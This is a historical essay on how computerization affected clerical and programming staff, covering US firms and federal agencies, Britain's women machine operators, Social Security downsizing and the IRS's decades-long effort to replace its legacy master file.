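Some skills fell out of use even when nobody lost pay. Weinberg described an insurance company that moved a tabulating machine operator with 23 years' service to a routine clerical job several grades lower, at the same salary. Most tabulating staff who changed to another type of work went to clerical jobs that involved no machines. Some of their colleagues did better by becoming computer operators, and former machine tabulators were the largest source of these operators.

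Job grades generally rose. A year after installation, 31 percent of the people from the affected units who stayed with their companies were in a higher grade, and 1.4 percent were in a lower one. Four in five of those who transferred into computer jobs moved up. This is evidence against the claim that computers quickly pushed most office staff into worse-paid work. But some of these people would have been promoted anyway, and the average grade in an office also rose when a low-paid clerk left and the company did not fill the post, even if nobody there had learned a new skill.

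In a 1955 article reprinted in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Impact of Automation*, Weinberg expected automation to increase the share of complex jobs and make many less skilled jobs obsolete. His later study found the complex jobs at the top of the office pay scale, but a typical company had only 29 people in them, too few to change its grade structure much.

The companies Weinberg studied were mostly large firms in growing industries, and the study ended one year after each computer was installed. When business later contracted at one company, it laid off staff whose work had moved to the computer. The researchers interviewed managers and union officials but did not collect data on employees' attitudes. They could show that a machine operator had become a clerk, but not how the operator felt or how much of the old skill remained.

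Few computer specialists at the time were in close touch with people who studied such effects. In *The Sociological Impact of Automation in the Office*, Hoos (1960) complained of a lag in communication between social scientists and people in operations research and management science. In computer work on nuclear fission, by contrast, concern about social consequences had begun to influence the direction of research. Hoos followed the paper with a book, *Automation in the Office* (1961).

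### Keeping the experts

By fiscal 1962 federal agencies were losing more of the people they had trained. In the Commission's survey, estimated voluntary departures from computer jobs rose from 10 in fiscal 1958 to 47 in 1961 and 124 in 1962. Programmers and analysts accounted for 93 of the 124. Growing staffs explain some of the increase, and the agencies filled 363 programming and analysis jobs in 1962, nearly four for every programmer or analyst who left.

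The Commission was more worried about who was leaving, and concluded that agencies were losing their more capable programmers and analysts to better-paying employers. One agency lost 8 of its 69 computer staff to private firms in a year and described them as very capable and well trained. Another lost two grade 12 employees to private offers of $10,000 and $12,000 a year. An agency that had lost four programmers and three analysts said it had trained most of its remaining ones itself and that they had only two years of specialized experience. It predicted that they would be "hard to hold when they are more experienced."

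Agencies could delay departures by promoting people. The Treasury said that its turnover among analysts was low partly because its computer operations were new and many people still had room to advance. Another agency found the federal grades adequate as long as it could keep training and promoting people. In major cities, however, its staff began to leave once they reached the top grade planned for them, so the agency could lose programmers just when they had become most useful.

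Federal agencies also competed with one another for staff. Of the 93 programmers and analysts who left in fiscal 1962, 48 went to employers outside the federal government and 44 to other federal agencies. If a programmer moved from the Veterans' Administration to the Treasury, the government still had the same number of programmers. But the Veterans' Administration had lost someone who knew its programs, and knowledge of veterans' benefits was less useful at the Treasury.

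Agencies could not count on much help from the Bureau of the Budget in dealing with manufacturers either. The Bureau, which reviewed requests to buy computers, had four data-processing specialists in October 1962. Its ordinary budget examiners worked through a checklist and called in the specialists if they found a problem. An agency that wanted to question a supplier's design in detail needed its own experts, many of whom had learned programming in courses the suppliers taught.

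The replacements also varied in quality. The Commission warned that almost a third of the 1962 vacancies had gone to people whom agencies rated average or below, but that share applies only to the 407 of 576 people the agencies rated. They considered 276 high quality, 128 average and three low. Analysts did best, with 42 of 50 rated high, compared with 125 of 185 programmers. The agencies were rating people they had chosen themselves, and "average" need not mean incompetent. Still, the Commission took the ratings as a sign that training existing employees could not meet the demand indefinitely.

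The agencies expected to fill another 980 computer jobs between fiscal 1963 and 1968, about 600 of them in programming and systems analysis. They could keep recruiting from within, but each year after a conversion, fewer of their candidates would have done the work by hand.

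## Britain's civil service and its computer staff, 1950s to 1970s

Women ran most of the punched-card machines in British government offices, and by the late 1950s some were also programming. *Compiling Inequalities* (Hicks, 2009) argues that the civil service then reserved the best computer jobs for men with management prospects, many of whom had no machine experience, and that its projects suffered as a result. According to its publisher's summary, Hicks's later book, *Programmed Inequality*, more bluntly faults the government for neglecting its largest trained technical workforce "simply because they were women."

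Hicks uses this history to explain why government computing disappointed its sponsors and why Britain lost its early lead in business computers. The evidence is much stronger for what happened inside government than for the decline of the industry.

### The machine grades

In 1948 the government created the Machine Operator Class for people who ran calculating, punched-card and accounting machines. Its three ranks, known as the machine grades, were Machine Assistant, Machine Operator and Senior Machine Operator. Only women could hold permanent posts in them. The official circular said the work would range "from the simplest to the most complex," but these women were not in the Clerical Class, whose members could hope for promotion to the Executive Class, which held middle managers.

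Two years earlier the government had stopped requiring women to resign when they married. Officials expected women to stay longer and press harder for promotion and equal pay. Hicks argues that the separate grades helped the government limit both. A Senior Machine Operator had usually risen as far as she could by about age 30. In 1953 women in that rank earned £385 to £460 a year, while the few men in it earned £460 to £570.

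The government conceded equal pay in 1954, but only for jobs in which it employed both sexes. A royal commission had estimated that such a rule would exclude 54 percent of women in the civil service, because they worked in women-only grades. On the nationalized railways, some women complained that they would have received equal pay if managers had not moved them from desk work to machines.

Supervisors had already found that machine work took ability. In a 1945 inquiry, they reported that women from academically selective grammar schools made better machine operators and even punched cards faster. Staff who could not learn the machines often went to clerical jobs, where they could end up with better prospects than the machine operators.

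At the Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, the new machine operator grade made it harder to find mistakes. In 1948 the agency asked to class the women who calculated positions from surveyors' measurements as machine operators, hoping the Treasury would then let it hire more of them. By 1951 the head of one section, who had first favored the change, called it ill-advised. The calculations required an understanding of the whole technical process, but the rules gave machine operators narrower training and duties. He compared the arrangement to two men adding up a ledger, where one adds the shillings and pence and calls out the figure to carry, and the other adds the pounds. If the total is wrong, nobody knows where the mistake came from.

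His superior suggested rearranging the work to suit the grade. A year later, a supervisor warned that if any of his four experienced Senior Machine Operators left, he would have to replace her with a well-qualified surveyor who was good at mathematics. The agency still had the knowledge it needed but could no longer replace that knowledge by hiring at the same grade.

### The programmer who trained her replacement

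In 1959 the Combined Tabulating Installation, a central office that handled payrolls and accounts for government departments, was preparing for an electronic computer. One of its Senior Machine Operators already did the programming, and managers wrote that she had "a good brain and a special flair for this type of work." But they decided to give the programming job to an Executive Officer, a junior member of the Executive Class, although none of the available officers could program. They planned for her to continue programming and help train the new officer for about nine months, then become his assistant. Her supervisors also discussed when she might leave to get married, according to an essay in Technology's Stories.

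According to the formal staffing report, none of the installation's machine operators was capable enough to program, but the managers' own minutes contradict this. The report also rejected recruiting well-educated young women as future programmers, on the grounds that they would find the punching dull, although new male recruits did not have to do any.

Officials wanted managers in these posts because they had begun to see computers as a way of running departments as well as processing their paperwork. But the women had had little chance to show they could manage. In the early 1950s the main clerical union had objected to Senior Machine Operators supervising staff outside the machine grades, and the government gave way. In 1962 a Treasury official wrote that these women were rarely found suitable for promotion into the classes above them.

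### The Treasury's methods experts

Jon Agar's history *The Government Machine* suggests another reason why computer posts moved up the hierarchy. It includes a chapter on the Treasury's organization and methods staff, who advised departments on office procedures and promoted mechanization. According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, the book argues that "expert movements," groups whose authority rested on their expertise, used machines to gain control over what the state did. A Times Higher Education review, *A Big Brother's dream machine*, describes standard forms and office routines as part of the same change. Experts who wanted this kind of control would have had good reason to put managers in charge of computers, regardless of their views on women.

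The two explanations are compatible. In 1962 J. D. W. Janes, an organization and methods specialist at the Treasury, wrote that most programmers would come from the 70,000 members of the Executive Class. He said they needed reasonable intelligence and certain aptitudes, but not degrees in mathematics. Many machine operators must have fitted that description, but women made up only 8 percent of the Executive Class as late as 1970, so the policy could exclude nearly all the women operators without mentioning sex.

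Before he became prime minister in 1964, Harold Wilson argued that more specialists should move into key government jobs, according to *1964-70 Labour Govts and Whitehall Reform* (Theakston, 2004). In computing, departments did almost the opposite by trying to turn general managers into specialists.

### A shortage of volunteers

Few of those managers wanted the work. Some feared that programming was a "backwater" that would stall their careers, while others disliked the shifts or the association with factory labor. When an appeal for programmers failed in the mid-1960s, officials reissued it with a paragraph explaining what a programmer did and a promise that anyone who didn't succeed could return to their old job. They lowered the minimum age for promotion to the Executive Class from 28 to 25, dropped a requirement for advanced school mathematics and considered ignoring aptitude test results.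 Some notices now described the jobs as "suitable for women."

The shortage reopened some opportunities for machine operators. By 1967 the Central Computing Bureau, which had replaced the tabulating office, was sending growing numbers of them on programming courses. Hicks found that many departments still treated programming as a natural next step for senior operators. The official preference for managers therefore never completely barred these women from programming, but it made their progress depend on how badly a department needed them.

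The bureau had moved to Norwich, about 100 miles from London, and promoted many young local recruits there. By 1969 it had 17 Senior Machine Operators under the age of 25, on a scale starting at £814 a year. A manager accepted that the young women it was promoting could do the work, but complained that they were "academically unqualified compared with clerical staff" and could soon earn more than some Executive Officers. Officials discussed lower pay and slower promotion for new recruits. Neither was introduced, but the manager said he would put off non-essential appointments. In 1970 the government created a new grade to give programmers and analysts better pay and careers, and barred the Machine Operator Class from putting forward candidates.

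Managers had long argued that training women was wasteful because they left to marry. In 1970–71 the central bureau lost 17 percent of its computer operators, but only a fifth of them left to marry, or between 3 and 4 percent of all operators. Junior programmers and analysts, most of them men, resigned at a rate of nearly 40 percent in 1970. Some Executive Officer trainees left for industry within three to six months. Training men was not the safe investment that officials had expected, although women promoted to the same jobs might also have left for higher pay.

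### Customs officers at Southend

Recruits without machine experience could still do well. In 1965 Customs and Excise, the department that collected duties on goods, advertised among its own staff for about nine programmers to join its computer unit at Southend-on-Sea. One successful applicant describes a full day of aptitude tests in *The Early Days of Customs & Excise Computing*, a memoir published by the LEO Computers Society. The unit was developing programs for trade statistics, payroll, warehousing and accounts.

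According to the memoir, a customs officer from Dover, rather old for a beginner, took to computers "like a duck to water" and eventually ran the department's computer development division. Officers like him knew the business that the programs were for, and the department offered them a career that could lead to senior management. The Senior Machine Operator in London knew the machines but not the business, and had no such career path.

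The Customs and Excise unit grew from about 70 people to about 2,000 in twenty years. To find enough staff, the department kept lowering the pass mark for its aptitude tests, though newer programming languages also made the work easier. It also lost talented staff after training them. In a case the author calls typical, one early programmer joined a mail-order company and became its managing director.

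The memoir is affectionate and not always reliable. Its author remembers the Post Office as the only other civil service computer user in 1965, but a government survey that year counted 45 administrative computers. He writes mainly about the programmers and managers. He describes one woman on the statistics team as technically brilliant, but most of the women he mentions prepared data on another floor, and programmers had to get past their supervisor to talk to them. Southend shows that knowledge of a department's work could make up for inexperience with machines, though not what the unit might have gained by also training the women who prepared data.

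### Did projects suffer?

Hicks's best evidence that staff shortages damaged projects is a survey of departments reported in a civil service union magazine in February 1970. Managers said almost unanimously that the supply of experienced staff was "wholly inadequate" and that current and planned projects had suffered. The union had a reason to publicize the problem, because it wanted better training and careers for its members, but the government's own files also record vacancies and postponed training.

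Promoting more machine operators could have helped. In about 1972, Executive Class staff held about a third of the government's computing jobs, and roughly 6 percent of their posts were vacant. About half of all computing staff prepared data, which works out to around 25 data preparation workers for every vacancy, so departments needed only a small minority of them to be able and willing to move up. Promotion would not have solved the whole problem, because many of the people already in senior posts were also inexperienced.

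Individual failures are harder to blame on grading. In 1965 the Treasury complained about an unreliable computer whose manufacturer could not guarantee its performance. In 1973 strikes by punching staff and operators delayed the computer system for a new sales tax. Poor prospects may have made these staff more willing to strike, but the government was also restraining wages across the economy. Another large installation was supposed to save about £420,000 over ten years. Hicks estimates that rising costs would have turned that saving into a loss of at least £2.5 million, which better programmers might not have prevented.

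A stronger test would compare offices that promoted their operators with similar offices that brought in managers. Staffing at the Atomic Energy Authority varied enough to make such a test possible. In the mid-1960s, men held all the scientific computer operating jobs at its Winfrith site, while women held all of them at Windscale. Hicks records who did the work but does not compare how well the two sites performed.

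Antonio Weiss's *The rise and fall of UK digital government* (2019) disputes the idea that government computing went badly in this period. Weiss places the British state among the world leaders of the 1960s and 1970s and quotes Agar on the overseas officials who came to learn from it. Weiss blames the loss of that position partly on a "myth of 'decline'" that persuaded later governments to copy private business. Britain could have led other governments and still made poor use of its staff. Central government had 4,640 trained computer staff in 1972, but that figure does not show how long they had done the work or whether they stayed.

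### The decline of the British computer industry

The argument that these staffing decisions also damaged Britain's computer industry is much weaker. Central government used only about 5 percent of the country's computers in 1970, although the wider public sector used more. Many American companies also passed over women for computer jobs in the 1950s, as Weinberg found, yet American manufacturers came to dominate the market. Discrimination alone therefore cannot explain why the American industry did better.

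By Hicks's own account, American firms, particularly IBM, were already making much of the best British work irrelevant by 1964 through better organization and manufacturing. The government did not create its new grade for programmers until 1970, six years later. Its earlier decisions about machine operators may have weakened its own computing offices, but it is hard to see how they could have reduced British manufacturers' sales much by 1964.

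American competition and the size of the market explain more. IBM supplied over 70 percent of the world's computer systems by value in the early 1970s, so it could spread the cost of designing a machine across far more sales than a British company that depended mainly on customers at home. Even in Britain, IBM had 38 percent of sales in 1971, against 32 percent for International Computers Limited (ICL), the country's main manufacturer.

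The government had created ICL in 1968 by arranging a merger between Britain's two main computer companies, which had already absorbed most of the others. It hoped to produce a competitor to IBM, but the merger also removed the competition between British firms. Officials secretly allowed British machines to cost up to 25 percent more than foreign ones, and some later concluded that such favors had weakened the company. Departments also needed several agencies to approve each computer, and three to six years could pass between the first request and installation.

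The government put much of its support into research and development. But Eric Moonman, a Labour member of Parliament, pointed out in 1969 that research, development and design made up only a quarter of the cost of launching an average invention in the United States. ICL's new range of large computers reached customers late, in the mid-1970s, when departments were starting to move away from big central installations.

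Hicks links this failure to staffing through the government's desire for control. Senior officials wanted a small group of trusted managers to run large central computers, and they encouraged ICL to build machines for that purpose. Hicks also quotes Agar's judgment that in government "skills were not in the right place" to recognize what small computers and networks could do. Officials with more practical experience might have seen the change coming sooner. But senior officials also wanted large machines because they believed in central administration and hoped to rival IBM, and they could have made the same mistake with a fairer promotion system. Hicks acknowledges that American competition and weak export sales contributed to the decline, and the evidence suggests they mattered more than the grading of government staff.

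### More staff and too little experience

By 1972 the government's computer workforce had grown by at least 25 percent a year for twelve years, so none of this happened because of cuts to computer staff. Some machines did replace workers. The Ministry of Pensions and National Insurance needed about 100 fewer staff when it put its own payroll on a computer. But it then recruited nearly 1,000 clerical staff, most of them to prepare and start up a larger machine for its national insurance records.

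Growth that fast leaves an office with many inexperienced staff even if promotion is fair. If an office grows by 25 percent a year and nobody leaves, only about half its staff will have been there for three years or more. The government lost 9 percent of its computer staff in 1968–69, not counting resignations for marriage. If the office also loses staff at that rate each year, the share falls to about 39 percent. Such an office especially needs to keep its experienced people and let them use what they know.

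The civil service often did the reverse, and was still doing so in 1982, when its computer center at Chessington was short of senior staff. A promotion board had turned down some of the center's own people, whatever their expertise in computing, because they did not meet the general standard for a Higher Executive Officer. The center could not fill the vacancies, so it had the same people cover the work without the promotion. It was also looking for ways to bring back women it had trained who had left to have children. An institution can lose expertise through the way it grades and promotes people, even while its total staff grows.

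## Job counts after twenty years of computers, 1970s and 1980s

Between 1956 and 1962, about one in ten of the Treasury employees whose work was computerized lost their jobs involuntarily. The government was growing then and had only a small number of expensive computers. By 1990, the largest agencies had dozens of times the computing power they had in the early 1970s. If computers eliminated clerical jobs slowly, the losses should have shown up by then.

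The federal government had a quarter fewer clerical jobs in 1991 than in 1974. It is hard to say how many of the lost jobs computers eliminated, because agencies were also renaming jobs, hiring contractors and working under political limits on staff.

### Clerks in the wider economy

Across the US economy, clerical work kept growing for most of this period. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, calculated from census data that clerical workers rose from just under one in ten workers in 1940 to one in five in 1980. The census category was broad and included bank tellers, insurance adjusters, postal clerks and teachers' aides. The heavy job losses that some people in the 1960s had predicted from the first computers did not happen.

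Clerical employment then fell between 1981 and 1982, for the first time in about 25 years. It had kept rising during the 1975 recession, even as total employment fell. The 1982 drop came just as offices were buying word processors and other machines based on microprocessors, but also during the deepest recession since the 1930s. Hunt and Hunt had no data on how much equipment clerks used or how much work they produced, so they could only look for indirect signs of automation in the job counts.

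Growing workloads can protect clerks' jobs, as they did at the General Services Administration between 1955 and 1962, and computers may themselves increase workloads. *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000*, a 1985 Office of Technology Assessment report written for two committees of Congress, predicted that computers would make information cheaper to handle and that organizations would therefore use more of it.

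Demand may respond less to cheaper processing in government than in business. A bank can use the savings to offer new kinds of account, but a pension agency's workload depends largely on how many pensioners there are. This could help explain why federal clerical jobs declined while those elsewhere increased, although Congress can also add to an agency's work by passing more complicated laws.

### Counting federal clerks

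The best official series begins in 1974, when the government started sorting its white-collar jobs into professional, administrative, technical, clerical and other. Laudon and Marr (1995), in *Information Technology and Occupational Structure*, used it to compare the federal workforce with the national one. Federal clerical jobs fell from 441,000 in 1974 to 331,000 in 1991, or from 31 percent of the total to 19 percent. Those percentages imply that the total grew from about 1.4 million jobs to 1.7 million. Clerical employment in the whole economy rose 32 percent over the same years.

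Some of the missing clerks had only changed job titles. Based on their interviews, Laudon and Marr thought that reclassification, mostly into better-paid technical jobs, might explain as much as half of the shift. Technical jobs grew by roughly 118,000, slightly more than the 110,000 clerical jobs lost. But many of the added technical jobs came from the "other" category, which the personnel office had first used for jobs it could not easily classify.

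Agencies also contracted out some clerical work during the Reagan administration. If a contractor's employee did the same typing on the same machine, the federal job count fell by one even though a computer hadn't replaced anyone.

The same records therefore support very different estimates. If half of the 110,000 jobs only changed titles, the government lost about 55,000. If clerical jobs had grown as fast as the white-collar total, there would have been about 528,000 in 1991, 197,000 more than there were. Neither figure separates the effect of computers from that of contracting out.

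Figures for the 1950s are less reliable. Jeff Neal, a former personnel chief at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote in a column that the government employed more than a million clerks in that decade, but only 123,000 by 2014 and 106,000 a few years later. He did not define a clerk or give a source for the million. The Post Office was still a government department in the 1950s, so including postal clerks, as the census did, would make the count much higher. Without knowing which jobs he counted, nobody can work out what share of federal clerical work disappeared after the 1950s.

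Neal attributed the lack of disruption partly to gradual change and partly to high turnover in the lowest-graded jobs. His explanation agrees with what the Treasury and the IRS reported in 1962, and it does not depend on whether the government started with a million clerks.

### Social Security, the IRS and the FBI

Laudon and Marr looked inside three agencies that were among the country's largest computer users: the IRS, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits. They conducted 155 interviews between 1985 and 1994 and obtained personnel records covering more than 600 job titles. They measured each agency's computing power in millions of instructions per second.

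They used the records to test several theories. Economists who treated computers as a substitute for labor expected fewer clerks and middle managers, as did theorists who thought computers would make it cheaper to supervise staff or buy outside services. Others expected computers to replace the managers who passed information up and down an organization. Institutional theorists predicted no general effect, because they thought politics, history and management would determine how each agency used its computers.

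The table gives the shares that Laudon and Marr reported, rounded. The last two rows combine those shares with the change in each agency's total staff.

| | Social Security, 1975–1990 | IRS, 1975–1990 | FBI, 1973–1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power, 1973 to about 1990 | 65-fold | 24-fold | 180-fold |
| Change in total staff | −17% | +38% | +11% |
| Clerical share of staff | 29% to 26% | 25% to 31% | 41% to 31% |
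| Administrative share of staff | 58% to 53% | 33% to 23% | 53% to 52% |
| Estimated change in number of clerical staff | −24% | +73% | −18% |
| Estimated change in number of administrative staff | −25% | −3% | +7% |

Laudon and Marr concluded that the changes were modest and inconsistent, and that growth in an agency's computing was a poor predictor of its mix of jobs. But they described changes in share as if they were changes in the number of workers. For example, they reported a clerical "expansion" of 6 percent at the IRS, when the clerical share of staff had risen by 6 percentage points and the number of clerical staff had grown by almost three-quarters. The results were even less consistent than their wording suggests, and not always modest.

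The results do not rule out an effect of computers either. Clerical staff grew only at the agency whose computing power had grown least, although three agencies are too few to establish a pattern. The FBI's 180-fold increase in computing power also started from almost nothing.

Administrative staff made up more than half of Social Security's workforce, so the paper cannot be right to equate them with managers there. The category probably included many of the people who took and decided claims. If so, the agency lost about as large a share of the people who could judge a case as of its clerks.

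Counts by job title give better evidence about the effect of computers. One group of titles includes mail and file clerks, data transcribers, coding technicians and others whose work fed the large systems. Social Security had about 26,000 of these employees at their peak in the early 1980s and about 12,500 by the end of the decade. Their number fell by about half while the agency as a whole shrank by about a quarter, which is consistent with computers replacing the people who prepared data. At the IRS, the number of these jobs rose until about 1987 and then dipped slightly.

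The number of computer specialists tripled at the IRS but hardly grew at Social Security, even though Social Security's computing power increased much more. Laudon and Marr were surprised because they had expected more machines to require more people to install and run them.

### A bargain over staff

The two agencies processed similar records on similar machines, but they faced different politics. The IRS collected money for a government in deficit, and Congress and successive presidents let it double its workforce between 1970 and 1990. Social Security spent money and had few supporters in the Reagan White House. By 1980, the agency's aging systems had nearly caused it to miss payments. According to Laudon and Marr (1994), in *Productivity and the Enactment of a Macro Culture*, the White House accepted the agency's plan to rebuild them on the condition that it cut 25,000 jobs.

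GAO's *Social Security* (1986) describes a plan to cut 17,006 full-time equivalent positions, or 21 percent, from the Social Security Administration between fiscal 1985 and fiscal 1990. The agency had employed 88,257 people at its peak in 1977 and had 83,588 at the end of fiscal 1984. It intended to rely on attrition and avoid layoffs.

A new system for processing claims was supposed to eliminate 5,325 of the positions. Under the old method, a claims representative interviewed the applicant and filled in forms. A data review technician checked the forms for errors and coded them, and a data transcriber typed them into the computer. With the new system, the representative would enter the information during the interview. The agency expected fewer processing errors, but it would also lose the second person who routinely read each claim.

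The agency based its estimate on a study of two field offices. Another 3,279 positions were to come from unspecified future improvements like those already planned. Of these, 2,300 were due in the last three years and were not tied to any identifiable project.

The savings soon fell short. In fiscal 1985, changes to computer systems saved the work of 345 full-time employees for a year, compared with the 611 budgeted. By March 1986 the agency had also abandoned a review of field offices that was supposed to save 2,000 positions. It now expected to save about 400 positions, not 1,000, by letting local offices approve almost all retirement and survivors' claims. Installation of the new claims terminals had slipped by 14 months, to November 1988.

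The staff cuts went ahead anyway. The plan called for 10,606 fewer positions by September 1988, the end of the fiscal year. The agency had cut about 13,100 by then, according to GAO's *Views of Agency Personnel on Service Quality and Staff Reductions* (1989), roughly 2,500 more than planned. The terminals that would make many of the cuts possible were not due to be finished until two months later, under the revised schedule.

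Computers therefore cannot account for all of the reduction. Part of it came from a 1985 deficit law, which led the agency to cut another 1,180 positions in fiscal 1986. The agency also had less work to do. The government had suspended most reviews of whether disabled people still qualified for benefits, and questions about a new tax on benefits took only 452 of the 1,483 work-years the agency had budgeted for them. The White House and Congress largely determined how many jobs the agency cut, though the new systems had more influence on which jobs it cut.

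This also makes the agency's productivity figures hard to interpret. Laudon and Marr found that productivity rose at Social Security after 1982, fell at the IRS and stayed fairly constant at the FBI. They measured Social Security's productivity as beneficiaries per employee, so cutting staff raised the figure even if the remaining staff answered fewer questions or left difficult cases waiting.

### Service after the cuts

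Most of the measures that Congress watched did not get worse. GAO's *Staff Reductions and Service Quality* (1988) compared the last quarter of 1987 with the same quarter a year earlier and found improvement on 12 of 20 indicators. In a January 1988 survey, 87 percent of clients rated the service good or very good, up from 78 percent in 1984. But by February 1988 the average appeal hearing took 222 days to complete, 50 days longer than in fiscal 1986.

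But the share of field office managers who told GAO that their office's performance was declining rose from 11 percent in 1986 to 47 percent in 1988. Of the managers who reported a decline in 1988, 91 percent cited reduced staff as a reason. Managers who saw stable or improving performance often credited automation, along with appointments and claims taken by telephone.

Several employees told GAO that offices did the work that counted toward agency targets and left other work undone. One said that overpayments to poor claimants kept growing because nobody had time to deal with them. Managers cited too much emphasis on performance measurements as a main cause of low morale, second only to the staff cuts. The staff may have been blaming the cuts for other frustrations, and GAO could not establish whether the cuts caused any of the changes in service.

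An office like this could improve its official statistics while its service got worse. In 1986 the agency did not systematically record how long visitors waited in its field offices, and it knew little about how often callers got a busy signal. At a 1990 hearing of the Senate Aging Committee, a senator said GAO had found that one in five callers to the agency's new national telephone line got a wrong answer that could cost them benefits. The agency put the share of correct answers at 97 percent. The senator also complained that the agency could not, until that summer, stop its computers from wrongly deducting health insurance premiums from benefit checks.

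Auditors nevertheless judged the reduction a qualified success. According to GAO's *Social Security Downsizing* (1991), the agency finished on time, saved $1.9 billion over six years, and kept payment accuracy stable and overall service at or near its previous level. But the agency relied on attrition instead of choosing which jobs to cut, and the resulting imbalances between offices harmed some services. It also lacked standards for how long its work should take, so it could not tell whether it needed more people or only needed to reassign its existing staff.

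An agency that shrinks through attrition, hiring few people, keeps many of its experienced staff for a time but trains few successors. The Social Security Advisory Board's *How the Social Security Administration Can Improve Its Service to the Public* (1999) described an experienced workforce that was about to retire in large numbers. The agency's total staff had fallen by 26 percent since 1982, while federal civilian employment had fallen by about 12 percent. Supervisors no longer had enough time to train people or review the quality of their work.

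Later decisions contributed to this. After a government-wide review in 1993 recommended one manager for every 15 employees, Social Security removed nearly a third of the managers and supervisors in its field offices and telephone centers. Still, the Board's findings fit the expectation that an agency loses expertise long after it buys its computers. In 1999 the agency still had many people who knew the work, but they had less time to pass it on and fewer years left to do so.

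### Fewer cases checked

The agency also reduced the number of decisions it checked. Reviewers re-examined a random sample of new retirement and survivors' claims to measure their accuracy. They looked at 214,000 cases a year between 1979 and 1983, about 101,000 in the next two years and 56,000 from 1986 to 1988. The agency planned to check 8,200 in 1989. It said that the causes of errors changed little from year to year and that it could use the reviewers better on special studies.

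GAO accepted that the smaller samples could still measure accuracy nationally and by region, but they were much less precise for individual offices. The agency could estimate a district office's error rate to within 2.6 percentage points with 214,000 cases, but with 8,200 the margin would be 13.65 points, far too wide to show which offices were making mistakes.

The sample planned for 1989 could have missed an important change even at the national level. The share of claims without payment errors fell from 97.1 percent in fiscal 1986 to 96.7 percent in fiscal 1987, which meant a 14 percent increase in the number of cases with errors. The drop was statistically significant because each year's estimate had a margin of error of only 0.15 points. If both years had had the planned margin of 0.37 points, the margin for the difference would have been about 0.52 points, and the 0.4-point drop could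 have been due to chance.

The agency attributed this drop to letting field offices approve claims that specialists in its service centers used to handle. A study in August 1987 found that the error rate on these claims was 2.1 percentage points higher than when specialists had processed the same types of claim. Officials expected field staff to improve with practice, and overall accuracy did recover to 96.8 percent in early 1988. The larger sample, which the agency was about to cut by 85 percent, had helped reveal the problem caused by moving work to less experienced staff.

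### The posts Britain did not count

In April 1982 a member of the British Parliament, Mr. Craigen, asked how many civil service clerical and administrative posts the government expected to lose to new information technology over the next few years, and how many it expected to downgrade. Barney Hayhoe, the minister replying for the Treasury, said the information was not available centrally and "could only be obtained at disproportionate cost," according to Hansard (1982), the official record of debates.

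Craigen was asking for a forecast, so departments may have kept records of past job losses that the answer did not mention. Hayhoe's letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, *Word processors*, described civil service trials of the machines and negotiations with the unions. But a trial in a few typing pools could not show how many posts would disappear across the civil service, or whether the typists would move to better or worse jobs.

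To forecast the effect of a new technology from an old one, a government needs to know how many people did the work before and after the old one was introduced, and how much the workload changed. It also needs records of transfers, new job titles and work sent to contractors. It cannot tell from total staff numbers alone whether an office replaced 100 clerks with machines, hired a contractor or stopped doing the work.

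Missing records can also bias a forecast, because forecasters without a count of what earlier systems saved have to rely on what the systems' sponsors expected to save. At Social Security, auditors compared the two and found that the estimated saving from computer changes in fiscal 1985 was 77 percent higher than the actual saving. This was one year at one agency, and later systems may have done better. But a forecaster who had only the budget would not have known that the estimate was too high.

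## Old systems, retiring programmers and contractors, 1970s to 2020s

Many of the computer programs that governments wrote in the 1960s and 1970s were still in use when their programmers retired. An agency can lose its knowledge of how such a system works long before anyone notices, because the computer goes on posting payments and printing notices. The loss becomes apparent when the law changes or claims suddenly multiply, and somebody has to alter the program.

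Suppose a flood delays the mail in one district in 1975, and a programmer at a benefit agency adds an instruction that cancels late penalties there. Her colleagues know the reason, so nobody updates the manual. Two years later a colleague writes a routine that happens to rely on her instruction, and eventually both retire. A programmer who finds the instruction in 2005 can see what it does but not whether anyone still needs it. Deleting it could break something else, so the safest choice is to leave it and write new code around it, which gives the next programmer more code to understand.

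Old programming languages add to the difficulty. COBOL, a business language from 1959, uses words that resemble English, but assembly language spells out the small operations of a particular type of computer. In assembly, a single rule about when a tax credit shrinks becomes a string of instructions to fetch one number, compare it with another and jump to a different part of the program. A competent programmer can learn either language, but finding out why an agency's code treats one group of taxpayers differently can take much longer, and the only person who knew may have left.

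### Replacing the IRS master file

The IRS still uses the master file it planned in 1959 as its main record of individual tax accounts. According to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), virtually all the agency's other systems depend on the file's output, directly or indirectly. A replacement has to give all of them correct data while the agency keeps processing each year's returns.

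In the 1990s the IRS tried to replace its processing systems through a program called Tax Systems Modernization. As in the 1960s, it planned to redeploy the people whose jobs would disappear. In January 1997 its technology chief, Arthur Gross, conceded that the agency had spent about $4 billion on systems that did not work "in the real world." A redeployment plan depends on the new technology working, because if it fails, the agency still needs people who know how to do the old work.

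Congress then paid for another attempt, starting with $295 million in fiscal 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Congress barred the IRS from spending this money on running its existing systems. The main project was the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), which the IRS abandoned in 2009, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. Its successor, CADE 2, moved taxpayer data to modern storage, but the old programs kept processing the accounts.

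By September 2024 the IRS had spent $2 billion on this latest effort to replace the individual master file. One major stage, due in 2014, had slipped to 2023 after the agency changed its plans several times. GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements* reports that the IRS also suspended two projects essential to the replacement. In 2021 the target for full replacement was 2030, and by September 2024 it was fiscal 2028. In March 2025 the IRS paused all 23 of its modernization programs, and it later drafted a plan to replace them with nine initiatives. Brookings' *Modernization and technology* notes that the agency has not published the details.

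Work on the master file continued all the same. The IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*, which covers progress up to spring 2026, reports that the agency rewrote six of the programs that prepare transactions for the file. It wrote the new versions in Java, a newer and widely taught language, used AI tools to improve the code, and put the programs into use. Two other new processing programs had run consistently since mid-2025. But the IRS had not finished moving the preparation programs out of assembly language, and it had not started on the programs that finalize accounts or on a new store for the accounts. The plan gives no date for retiring the old file, and it cuts spending on tax account systems from $316 million in fiscal 2026 to $271 million in fiscal 2027.

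### The third generation of programmers

According to the same plan, new IRS staff are increasingly unfamiliar with the old languages and data structures, "except for a subset of employees who are retirement eligible." These employees are unlikely to have written the original code, since someone who was 25 when the pilot service center opened in 1961 turned 65 in 2001. They must have learned the system from its first programmers or their successors.

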